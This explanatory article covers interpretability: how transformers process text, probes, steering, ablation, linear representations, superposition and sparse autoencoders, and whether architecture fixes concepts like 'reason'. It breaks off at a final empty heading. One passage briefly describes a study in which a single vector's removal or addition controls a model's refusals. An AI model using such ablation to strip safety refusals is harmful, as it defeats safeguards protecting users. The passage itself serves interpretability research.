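# Can a transformer's architecture fix concepts such as "philosophy" or "reason", and with them how a model frames problems?

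## What would it mean for a transformer to fix a concept?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns words into lists of numbers, called vectors, and reworks them through many layers of arithmetic. Interpretability researchers, who study what these numbers encode, have found that some of the numbers track recognisable concepts, such as a famous bridge or the truth of a statement.

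That finding raises a broader possibility. If a model has something like a concept of "reason" or "philosophy", perhaps the transformer's design put it there and also determines in advance whether the model treats a problem as something to calculate, look up or argue about. The word "fix" combines several ideas here, and each needs its own evidence. Separating them requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

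### One sentence through the model

Before a transformer processes the text "The reason for the delay was", a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, perhaps six here, one per word. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and far longer in large models today. At this stage the vector for "reason" is the same whether the text is about a late train or the limits of human reason.

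The embedding at each position is the starting value of a vector called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's output.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to give every position a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

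softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. Consider the last position, "was". The head takes the dot product of its query with the key at each position so far, which gives one score per position, and divides the scores by √d. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, and the head uses the results as weights to average the value vectors. If training has produced a head that links verbs to their subjects, "reason" gets a large weight, and information from that position flows into "was". A fourth matrix maps the average back into the residual stream.

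Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the number of components in each query and key. If the components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

Language models of this kind also mask attention, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, the vector at "reason" can reflect only "The" and "reason", so it cannot encode that the word here means the cause of a delay and not a faculty of the mind. The model can combine "reason" with "delay" only at "delay" or later, so a search for the concept limited to the position of "reason" may miss the meaning the sentence gives the word.

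After attention comes a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately:

max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first matrix expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original base model), the max sets negative values to zero, and the second matrix shrinks the result back to the original size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this step, in which the columns of the first matrix detect patterns and the rows of the second hold what to add to the residual stream when a pattern occurs.

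The model repeats this pair of steps in each layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. It then multiplies the final vector at "was" by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A last softmax turns the scores into probabilities for "snow", "a", "that" and every other token. To write text, the model samples one token, appends it and runs again. To train the model, engineers compare its probabilities with the token that came next in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts all the matrices slightly to make that token more likely.

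### What the designers specify and what training supplies

| Part | Specified by the designers | Supplied by training |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One vector of a set length per token | The numbers in each vector |
| Attention | The formula, the mask, the number of heads | The query, key, value and output matrices |
| Feed-forward network | Two matrices with a non-linear step between them, the same at every position | The contents of both matrices |
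| Unembedding | One linear map, then a softmax | The entries of the map |

"Architecture" refers to the middle column and "weights" to the right-hand one. The line between them is partly a matter of choice. Vaswani and colleagues encoded word order with a fixed pattern of sines and cosines, then tried learned vectors instead and got nearly identical results.

No word appears in the middle column. The row for "reason" typically starts as random numbers, and swapping the labels of "reason" and "turnip" before training would leave the architecture unchanged. The architecture still constrains what a model can learn. Elhage and colleagues show this with the smallest case, a transformer with no layers, which only multiplies a token's embedding by the unembedding. Such a model cannot move information between positions, so it can at best approximate how often each token follows another in the training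 text. For example, it can learn how often "Obama" follows "Barack", or how often "why" and "for" follow "reason". The architecture limits the model to these frequencies, which it learns from the data. The resulting model contains a vector for the word "reason", but not what anyone would call a concept of reason.

### Three senses of "reason"

"A representation of reason" might mean the vector for the word, but these vectors don't correspond one to one with concepts. The noun for a cause, the noun for a justification, the name of a mental faculty and the verb are all spelled "reason", so they generally share an embedding. Many tokenisers also give the capitalised "Reason" a separate token with its own embedding.

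The concept of reason could also be the class of problems that call for reasoning. This class includes logic puzzles but not requests for the capital of Peru, whether or not they contain the word "reason". A model represents the class if its activations (the vectors it computes while it runs) differ systematically between problems that call for reasoning and problems that don't. Interpretability researchers call a direction in the activations that tracks such a difference a "feature". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features can function partly as human concepts do, because one feature unites many different descriptions of the same thing. They cite a feature found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and another for transit infrastructure that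 responds to ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

The third sense is the activity of reasoning, which is a process rather than a direction in a vector space. It consists of the steps a model takes from a problem to a conclusion, whether inside its layers or in text it writes. A pocket calculator adds without representing the category "addition", and a model might likewise work through a proof without representing the category "proof".

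"Philosophy" can likewise mean three things: the vector for the word, the class of philosophical problems ("Does a promise to someone who has died still bind?"), and the activity of drawing distinctions and testing them against counterexamples. The gap between word and class may be wider here, since "philosophy" is also the name of a university department and is used in phrases like "our company's philosophy". A direction that tracks the word could respond to a course catalogue but not to the question about the promise.

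### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for the class of reasoning problems, they would train a probe to tell activations on puzzles from activations on recall questions, then test it on new problems. A linear probe yields a concept direction, the line along which the two groups separate. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing the letters of a word into a pond. Good enough equipment could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. A probe can also learn the task on its own, so researchers compare its accuracy with a control in which they scramble the labels, as Ferrando and colleagues explain.

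Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Researchers often build the vector by taking the average activation on examples that show the concept and subtracting the average on examples that do not. Some steer with a single feature instead. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge. The direction that a probe finds may not be the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

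Ablation removes a component or direction to see what depends on it. Researchers may set an activation to zero, or replace it with an average or with its value on another input. Setting it to zero or adding noise can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so a drop in performance may reflect general damage. Control ablations of the same size help check for this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features and ablates them in sets. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the answer in up to 27% of cases. Ablating sets of equal size that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and ablating random sets in 1%. Much of what the probe had picked up was information the model hardly used.

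### A test for problem framing

Problem framing covers what kind of task a model takes a problem to be, which facts it treats as relevant and which method it starts with. The idea comes from research on people. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises studies in which students solved algebra story problems with identical equations in different ways, and made different errors, depending on how the story presented the problem.

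To see how a model frames a problem, we could ask it how a ferry's crew should fill the lifeboats when there are 100 passengers and 60 seats. The response might begin by working out loading times, recalling maritime rules, or asking what claim each passenger has to a seat. Each opening makes different facts relevant.

Rewording the question would probably change the opening, but it would change the text and the model's internal state together, so the experimenter could not tell which representation was responsible. *StateSwap* (2026) therefore aims to compare the internal states that one multiple-choice question produces under different prompt framings, and to align them by intervening on the states themselves. Millière and Buckner take the principle behind such experiments from the philosophy of science: one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change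 the second while everything else stays fixed. To test framing this way, an experimenter would keep the problem's wording the same, change one internal representation, and check whether the method or the choice of relevant facts changes.

A changed answer is not enough. Steering towards "philosophy" might produce the same loading plan with the word "ethics" scattered through it. It might also push the output towards a conclusion without altering the work that leads there. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built an experiment that can tell these cases apart. They fine-tuned language models of about 7 billion parameters to track a state s through a series of moves m, where each new state is the move applied to the last one:

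sₜ = mₜ sₜ₋₁

Part of the state can be worked out by counting the moves, but the rest, a hidden bit, depends on their order. The researchers flipped the model's internal record of that bit and left the visible text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited record, its next state should follow from the flipped value. It did on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a state to compute from rather than a ready-made answer.

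Shih and colleagues then tried a standard steering method on the first version of the task. It produced the intended next state on 64% of test items, nearly matching the earlier result. Yet no more than about 13% of the steering vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the part of the activations that held the record. In two word tasks, turning verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish, the steering vectors that worked were respectively 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in the model's own activations, and steering at a natural scale did little. The researchers say later layers might convert a steering vector into the proper record, but we can't tell from a steered output alone what the model computed it from.

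A comparable test for the ferry would change a fact that matters under only one framing, such as how fast the crew can load a boat. If steering has changed the model's framing from logistics to fairness, its answer should depend less on loading speed and more on facts about the passengers.

### Four claims in one question

With these terms in place, the claim that a transformer's architecture fixes a concept, and with it how the model frames problems, comes apart into four:

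1. The model represents the concept.
2. The architecture, and not the training data, put the representation there.
3. The representation is stable: it stays the same across contexts and through further training.
4. The representation governs problem framing.

"Represents" has a weak and a strong sense. Millière and Buckner report that mainstream philosophical theories set three conditions for representation: an activation pattern must carry information about a feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to get the feature wrong. Probes provide evidence only about the first. Claim 1 uses the weak sense, which requires only that first condition, so it leaves open whether the model uses the information. Even a representation that meets all three conditions might influence some behaviour without affecting how the model frames problems.

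The answer to the title question is yes only if all four claims hold. If only the second fails, a stable concept directs how the model frames problems, but the training text fixed that concept rather than the architecture. None of the four claims guarantees the next, and the clearest examples involve concepts very different from "reason".

Proteins are a case where the first claim holds and the second fails. Biologists train transformers on sequences of amino acids. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning for genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention links in such models join amino acids that sit close together in the folded molecule, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Up to 51% of attention lands on the sites where proteins bind other molecules, against a background of 4.8%. The review adds that attention patterns are correlational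 and do not prove that the models rely on structure for their predictions, but the first claim requires only that the models contain the information. They learned it from the sequences, since the attention formula was devised for translating German and contains nothing about binding sites.

For word order, the second claim holds and the third is at best partly true. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that a transformer with random weights, no training and no positional encoding already carries information about where each token stands. This happens because the mask makes later positions average over more vectors than earlier ones, and averages over more vectors vary less. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*,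 found that neighbouring positions also have similar vectors, because they average over almost the same set. They scored how often a nearer position also had the more similar vector, with chance at about 0.5. Untrained models scored between 0.97 and 1.00 in every layer after the embeddings. After training on small digit tasks, the scores in the last two layers fell to between 0.76 and 0.88, and in one example the variance pattern that Chi and colleagues had described was reversed in the final layer. However, Chi and colleagues found that their pattern survived in a fully trained language model, and the models of Zuo and colleagues had only about 10 million parameters. Training may therefore rearrange the positional information that the architecture supplies more than it erases it, but a direction found before training would be an unreliable guide to position afterwards.

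Even a stable representation of a concept may not govern how a model frames problems. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) examined a close analogue, the finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a settled one. Whether a loss is open or closed depends on how a person frames the decision. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in Google's Gemma 3 4B model that separated settled outcomes from paper ones. It also separated them on new prompts written by another model, though less sharply on prompts that asked for a risk decision. They then steered the model along this direction on 648 risk-decision prompts, at five strengths and in both directions. The median changes in bet size and chosen risk level were zero every time. Within matched pairs, the strength of the representation did not predict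 the choice either.

A null result of this kind proves little if the intervention could not have worked. Walsh and Barkett checked this by asking the model to label each scenario "settled" or "paper". Steering raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. So it barely affected even the judgement that the direction was supposed to encode, and another direction or layer might work better. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a readout predicted fairly well how committed a model was to its next action, but no edit reliably redirected the action. The paper warns against concluding that the representation plays no causal part. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to change the digit that a model carries between columns in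 addition by swapping in activations from another sum. Across 64 pairs of problems, the swap never produced the complete answer that the changed carry should give. The experimenters may have intervened in the wrong place, or the model may not use the kind of carry they assumed.

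## How is an abstract concept represented in a trained model?

Interpretability researchers usually work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes concepts as directions in the space of its activations. The hypothesis grew out of research on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen", so a similar step led from the male word to the female word in both pairs. How often such steps work depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that a set of embeddings called GloVe solved 75% of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in earlier tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

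### From word pairs to a definition

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form for concepts with two values, such as male and female. They work with the last step of a language model. Let λ(x) be the final vector that the model computes from a text x, and γ(y) the vector for word y in the unembedding matrix. The probability of each next word is then

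P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A concept W, in their account, is anything that can vary while the rest of the output stays the same. "King" and "queen" differ in gender but not in rank, so they form a counterfactual pair, and so do "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if a single vector γ_W exists such that every pair satisfies an equation of this form:

γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W, with α > 0

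The length α may differ from pair to pair, but the direction may not.

This definition also yields a probe. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum in the softmax, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W

The direction that links the words therefore also measures, from the text alone, which of the two words the model favours.

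To steer the model, the experimenter adds a second vector, λ_W, to λ(x). When W is gender, adding λ_W should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" but leave the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, because capitalization has nothing to do with gender. This requires λ_W · γ_W > 0, and λ_W · γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that can vary independently of W.

Relating the two vectors takes a notion of angle, and training does not settle one. The probabilities depend only on the dot products λ(x) · γ(y). If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, every dot product stays the same, but the angles between word vectors change. Park and colleagues therefore choose the geometry by a rule: concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. They call an inner product (a formula for computing lengths and angles) that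 obeys this rule a causal inner product. Assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. The same matrix turns a word direction into a steering vector, λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W. Other formulas would also satisfy the rule, and the researchers say they have no principle for singling this one out.

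"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts correspond to directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. It used 27 concepts, mostly from grammar, word meaning and translation. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction far better than the differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A French–Spanish direction built from single words also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

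Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular where the theory predicts it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 components, and two random directions in a space that large are typically nearly perpendicular too, with a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the inverse covariance can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The rise of "queen" is harder to dismiss because it concerns the model's output rather than the angles between its vectors.

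The larger difficulty for "reason" and "philosophy" is finding suitable word pairs, since it is hard to think of two words that differ only in whether they are philosophical. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists reliance on single-token pairs as a limit of earlier methods. The theory also covers only the last layer, as does the argument in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that the softmax and the training loss promote linear structure. Yet Lee and colleagues find that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and they consider the explanation an open problem.

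### Finding a direction from examples

When a concept has no word pairs, the difference between average activations that researchers use for steering can serve as its direction. Suppose a model's activations had only two components, and we recorded them on two puzzles and two recall questions:

| Problem | Activation | Score along (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle A | (4, 3) | 15 |
| Puzzle B | (6, 1) | 19 |
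| Recall question A | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Recall question B | (3, 0) | 9 |

The activations average (5, 2) for the puzzles and (2, 1) for the recall questions. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 1), the difference-in-means direction. An activation's score is its dot product with this direction. The point halfway between the averages, (3.5, 1.5), scores 3 × 3.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 12, which can serve as the threshold.

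A fifth problem produces the activation (5, −1). It scores 3 × 5 + 1 × (−1) = 14, so we class it as a puzzle. We can also use the same vector to steer the model. Adding (3, 1) to the activation of recall question B gives (6, 1), which is the activation of puzzle B. Real data never match this exactly, but the procedure is the same with thousands of components. Abstract concepts can have directions of this kind. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a "truth direction" that lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones across many topics.

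### More concepts than dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions, and one with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096. A language model probably needs far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper also led by Elhage, popularised the idea that networks fit them in by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, an activation h is a weighted sum:

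h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each W is the direction of one feature, each x is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant vector.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If we ignore b and only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero, as the feed-forward network does, leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features register at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. More dimensions also help, because the directions can be much closer to perpendicular.

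A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features without knowing them in advance. It first computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + c (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, weighted by the constant c.

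The second term is needed because many combinations rebuild an activation equally well. With the three directions above, (1, 0) equals both W₁ and 2W₁ + W₂ + W₃. The strengths add up to 1 in the first combination and 4 in the second, so training favours the first. Favouring smaller totals can also produce misleading features. If W₁ and W₂ nearly always occur together, a spare dictionary entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) can describe the pair with a total strength of 1 instead of 2. An SAE might therefore learn a feature for philosophy in university prospectuses instead of a general feature for philosophy.

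*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) measures how well SAE features match known concepts. The test sentences followed one pattern, as in "the actor will see the chef", so the researchers knew which concepts to expect. The SAEs kept only the strongest few features for each sentence instead of using a penalty. On ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, the SAE accounted for 98% of the variation in the activations. Yet a typical concept's feature had only a 73% chance of being stronger on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, where guessing would give 50%. In five other models the figure ranged from 81% to 98%. When the researchers supplied the right concepts during training, it was at least 97% in all six, so the activations contained the information even when the unsupervised SAE divided it up differently. An SAE can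 therefore reconstruct activations accurately without having features that match the concepts a researcher has in mind.

### Displacements, readouts and terms in a sum

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering vectors, probes and SAE features are different mathematical objects, so evidence about one does not automatically support claims about another. All three are stored in the same form, as a list with one number for each component of the activation.

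A steering vector is a step from one activation to another, like (3, 1) in the puzzle example, while a probe is a formula that turns an activation into a number. The best step for steering may not give the best probe. If we score the four activations with weights of (1, 1), both puzzles get 7 and both recall questions get 3, a cleaner separation than before. The fifth activation scores 4, below the halfway threshold of 5, so it now counts as recall. An SAE feature is a term in a sum, and its strength depends on the other terms. W₁ had a strength of 1 in one description of (1, 0) and 2 in the other.

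Displacements and readouts change differently when we change coordinates. Suppose we double the second component of every activation and halve the weights that later layers apply to it, so that the model computes exactly what it did before. The displacement (3, 1) becomes (3, 2), because the activations it connects have moved apart. The readout (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), so that it still gives the same scores. If we use the displacement as a readout, the fifth activation, now (5, −2), scores 11 against a threshold of 16.5, so its classification changes from puzzle to recall even though the model behaves as before. We can convert between displacements and readouts using an inner product, such as the one Park and colleagues proposed, but we have to choose which inner product to use.

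Yao and colleagues find such switches in published research. One well-known study of how models refuse harmful requests used a single difference-in-means vector in two ways. It added the vector to activations, where the vector's length matters, and it removed the activations' component along the vector, where only the direction matters. Both interventions worked. The conclusion that one direction controls refusal relies on both results, and neither is enough to establish it alone.

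In attention heads, the architecture itself permits a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix Λ, we can multiply a head's query matrix by Λ and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of Λ, and the dot product of every query q and key k stays the same:

(Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = q · k

Suppose an attention head has the query (2, 1) and the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1). The scores are 2 and 3, and the cosine between the keys is 0.71. If we multiply the second component of every query by 10 and divide that of every key by 10, the query becomes (2, 10) and the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The scores are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the keys rises to 0.995. Both versions compute the same thing, and the cosine changes only because it depends on the coordinates that each set of weights happens to use. A researcher who looked only at the cosine might wrongly conclude that the second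 version treats the two tokens as nearly interchangeable.

Many transformers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which marks word order by rotating pairs of query and key components. This restricts which changes of coordinates preserve the model's function, since two components that rotate together must also be scaled together. But different pairs can still have different scales, so lengths and cosines remain unreliable. This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using cosine similarity to choose which stored keys to discard. Two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they object to explaining its success by cosine similarity. They propose measuring how much the attention score changes, on average over the queries the model produces, when one key replaces another. A change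 of coordinates doesn't affect this measure.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since it has only one set of weights. But they say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion should first show that the angles recur across training runs. Their result does not undermine comparisons of concept directions in the residual stream, because changing the query and key coordinates leaves the residual stream unchanged.

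### Concepts that need more than one direction

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a single direction, and a weak version, in which some features are. Lee and colleagues collect several counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle.

One direction is not enough to represent the days of the week as a circle. If Monday is at the rightmost point of a circle of radius 1 and the other days are spaced evenly around it, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, so the horizontal direction alone cannot distinguish them. There is also no fixed displacement for "the next day", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. Moving forward by a day is a rotation, which needs a plane. The plane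 is still a linear subspace, as Yao and colleagues point out, so the circle is evidence against one direction per concept but not against every form of linearity. Other experiments have found spirals, for example in how models represent the numbers in two-digit addition.

Many abstract concepts also lack a natural opposite, so a direction from one value to another has no obvious starting point. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier theory to such concepts. It gives a feature like "is an animal" its own vector and represents a set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the categories at its corners. The theory predicts that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". The researchers report that this prediction holds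 in Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges both this paper and the 2023 one, arguing that perpendicular vectors and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where the theory predicts they shouldn't.

A more demanding test is whether the geometry predicts which things have which properties. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats each attribute as a direction with a threshold, which divides the space in two. A concept is then the region where several attributes hold at once. The region for "bird" might be where "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly" overlap, and "eagle" would be a smaller region inside it. Xiong estimated each attribute's direction from the difference in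 means, corrected for how the activations spread within each group:

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + cI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the examples with (+) and without (−) the attribute. The term cI, a small constant times the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable. The correction turns a displacement into a readout, and in the puzzle example it moves (3, 1) towards the better readout, (1, 1).

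Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method predicted attributes of animals, plants and foods with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 78 to 83 out of 100. Scores were 74 to 75 for cognition, the domain closest to "reason" and "philosophy", and 70 to 72 for events. Random directions scored about 45 to 50. Xiong suggests that abstract concepts depend on more complicated or situational attributes, which the models encode less directly. Larger models in the LLaMA-3 family, up to 70 billion parameters, improved most in the abstract domains. GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels, so part of the gap could come from less consistent labels for abstract words. Even so, a concept like philosophy may be better described as a region with several boundaries than as one direction.

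Some of what a model represents is not a set of concepts at all. "Reason rules passion" and "passion rules reason" contain the same three concepts, and adding up one vector for each gives the same total. Zhang and McCoy propose that models combine each word with its grammatical role before adding. In their scheme, every word has a vector f and every role a vector r, and the representation is a sum of products:

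f(reason) ⊗ r(subject) + f(rules) ⊗ r(verb) + f(passion) ⊗ r(object)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of products of each component of one vector with each component of the other. Swapping "reason" and "passion" now changes the sum. A linear transformation of such sums accounted for more than 90% of the variation in three embedding models' representations of simple sentences, and more than 60% in three language models. An argument depends on this structure, which a single direction for "reason" would not capture.

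### What a probe cannot establish

The puzzle example shows how a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the next layer takes in only one combination of the two components, the first minus three times the second. The puzzles (4, 3) and (6, 1) give −5 and 3, and so do the recall questions (1, 2) and (3, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1) separates the two groups perfectly, but the next layer receives the same two values from each. Steering along (3, 1) would not change the layer's input either, however much of that vector we add, because 3 − 3 × 1 = 0. Real layers take in many combinations, and the experimenter does not know beforehand which ones matter.

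Probes can also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Park and colleagues give the example that if French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for French could include gender. A probe for reasoning problems might similarly detect numerals or long questions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a boundary between two groups does not ensure that one consistent step leads across it. Even an accurate probe may therefore give no usable steering vector.

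A failed probe is also inconclusive. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing black pieces from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The model represented the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers first tried. A model might likewise sort problems in a way that affects its behaviour but doesn't match the human category of reasoning.

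Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone claiming a linear representation should name the model, the layer, the exact feature and the texts used to test it, and should say whether the claim is that the information is present or that the model uses it. For example, a direction that separates English logic puzzles from trivia in one layer of one model would be evidence that the information is present in that layer for those texts. It would not show whether the same direction works in other contexts, such as legal arguments or puzzles in French.

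## Does the attention architecture contain any concepts before training?

A concept direction in a trained model could come from the training text, the architecture, or the random numbers the model started with. A symmetry argument, based on swapping two words everywhere before training begins, shows that the architecture contributes almost nothing to the directions for particular words.

### Exchanging "reason" and "turnip"

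Suppose "reason" and "turnip" are each a single token, and we swap them throughout the training corpus, so that "a reason for being late" becomes "a turnip for being late". In the untrained model, we also swap the two words' rows in the embedding table and in the unembedding matrix, but leave the attention and feed-forward weights unchanged.

Let π stand for the exchange, θ for the model's weights, and f_θ(x) for the next-token probabilities that the model computes from a text x. Then

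f_πθ(πx) = π f_θ(x)

On the altered text, the altered model gives the same probabilities as before, with the two labels swapped. A transformer uses a token's identity only to look up its vector in a table at the start and to label a score at the end. Looking up "turnip" in the altered table returns the vector that "reason" used to have, so every layer in between receives the same numbers as before.

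A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens shows the arithmetic:

| Token | Embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| reason | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| turnip | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| the | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The model's only layer averages the embeddings of the text so far. For "the reason", the average of (1, 1) and (1, 0) is (1, 0.5). Its dot products with the unembedding rows are 2 for "reason", 0.5 for "turnip" and 1.5 for "the", which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.55, 0.12 and 0.33. After the exchange, the text is "the turnip" and the embedding of "turnip" is (1, 0), so the average is again (1, 0.5). The probabilities are now 0.55 for "turnip", 0.12 for "reason" and 0.33 for "the".

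Training preserves the match. Suppose the next token in the corpus is "the". Gradient descent lowers the score of each wrong token by moving its unembedding row away from (1, 0.5), in proportion to the token's probability. With a learning rate of 1, the row for "reason" moves from (2, 0) to (1.45, −0.27). In the altered model, the row for "turnip" makes exactly that move. In general, if L is the training loss and η the learning rate,

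πθ − η∇L(πθ, πx) = π(θ − η∇L(θ, x))

The left side is one training step of the altered model on the altered text, and the right side is one step of the original model with the rows exchanged afterwards. Since the two results are equal after one step, they remain equal after any number of steps.

The remaining premise is that the designers draw every row of the starting weights from the same distribution. The rows for "reason" and "turnip" still start out different in any one run, because they are separate random draws, but θ and πθ are equally likely starting points. Over many runs, the altered corpus therefore produces the same range of models as the original, with the labels exchanged. Any advantage goes to whichever word the text uses in the role that "reason" has in the original corpus, whereas an architecture that favoured the word itself would favour it in both corpora.

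In the altered corpus, "turnip" appears where "reason" did, such as after "for this" and before "why", so the model should learn for "turnip" whatever it would have learned for "reason". The argument shows only that the architecture doesn't tie any pattern of use to a particular word. The architecture may still make some patterns easier to learn than others.

### Testing the premises

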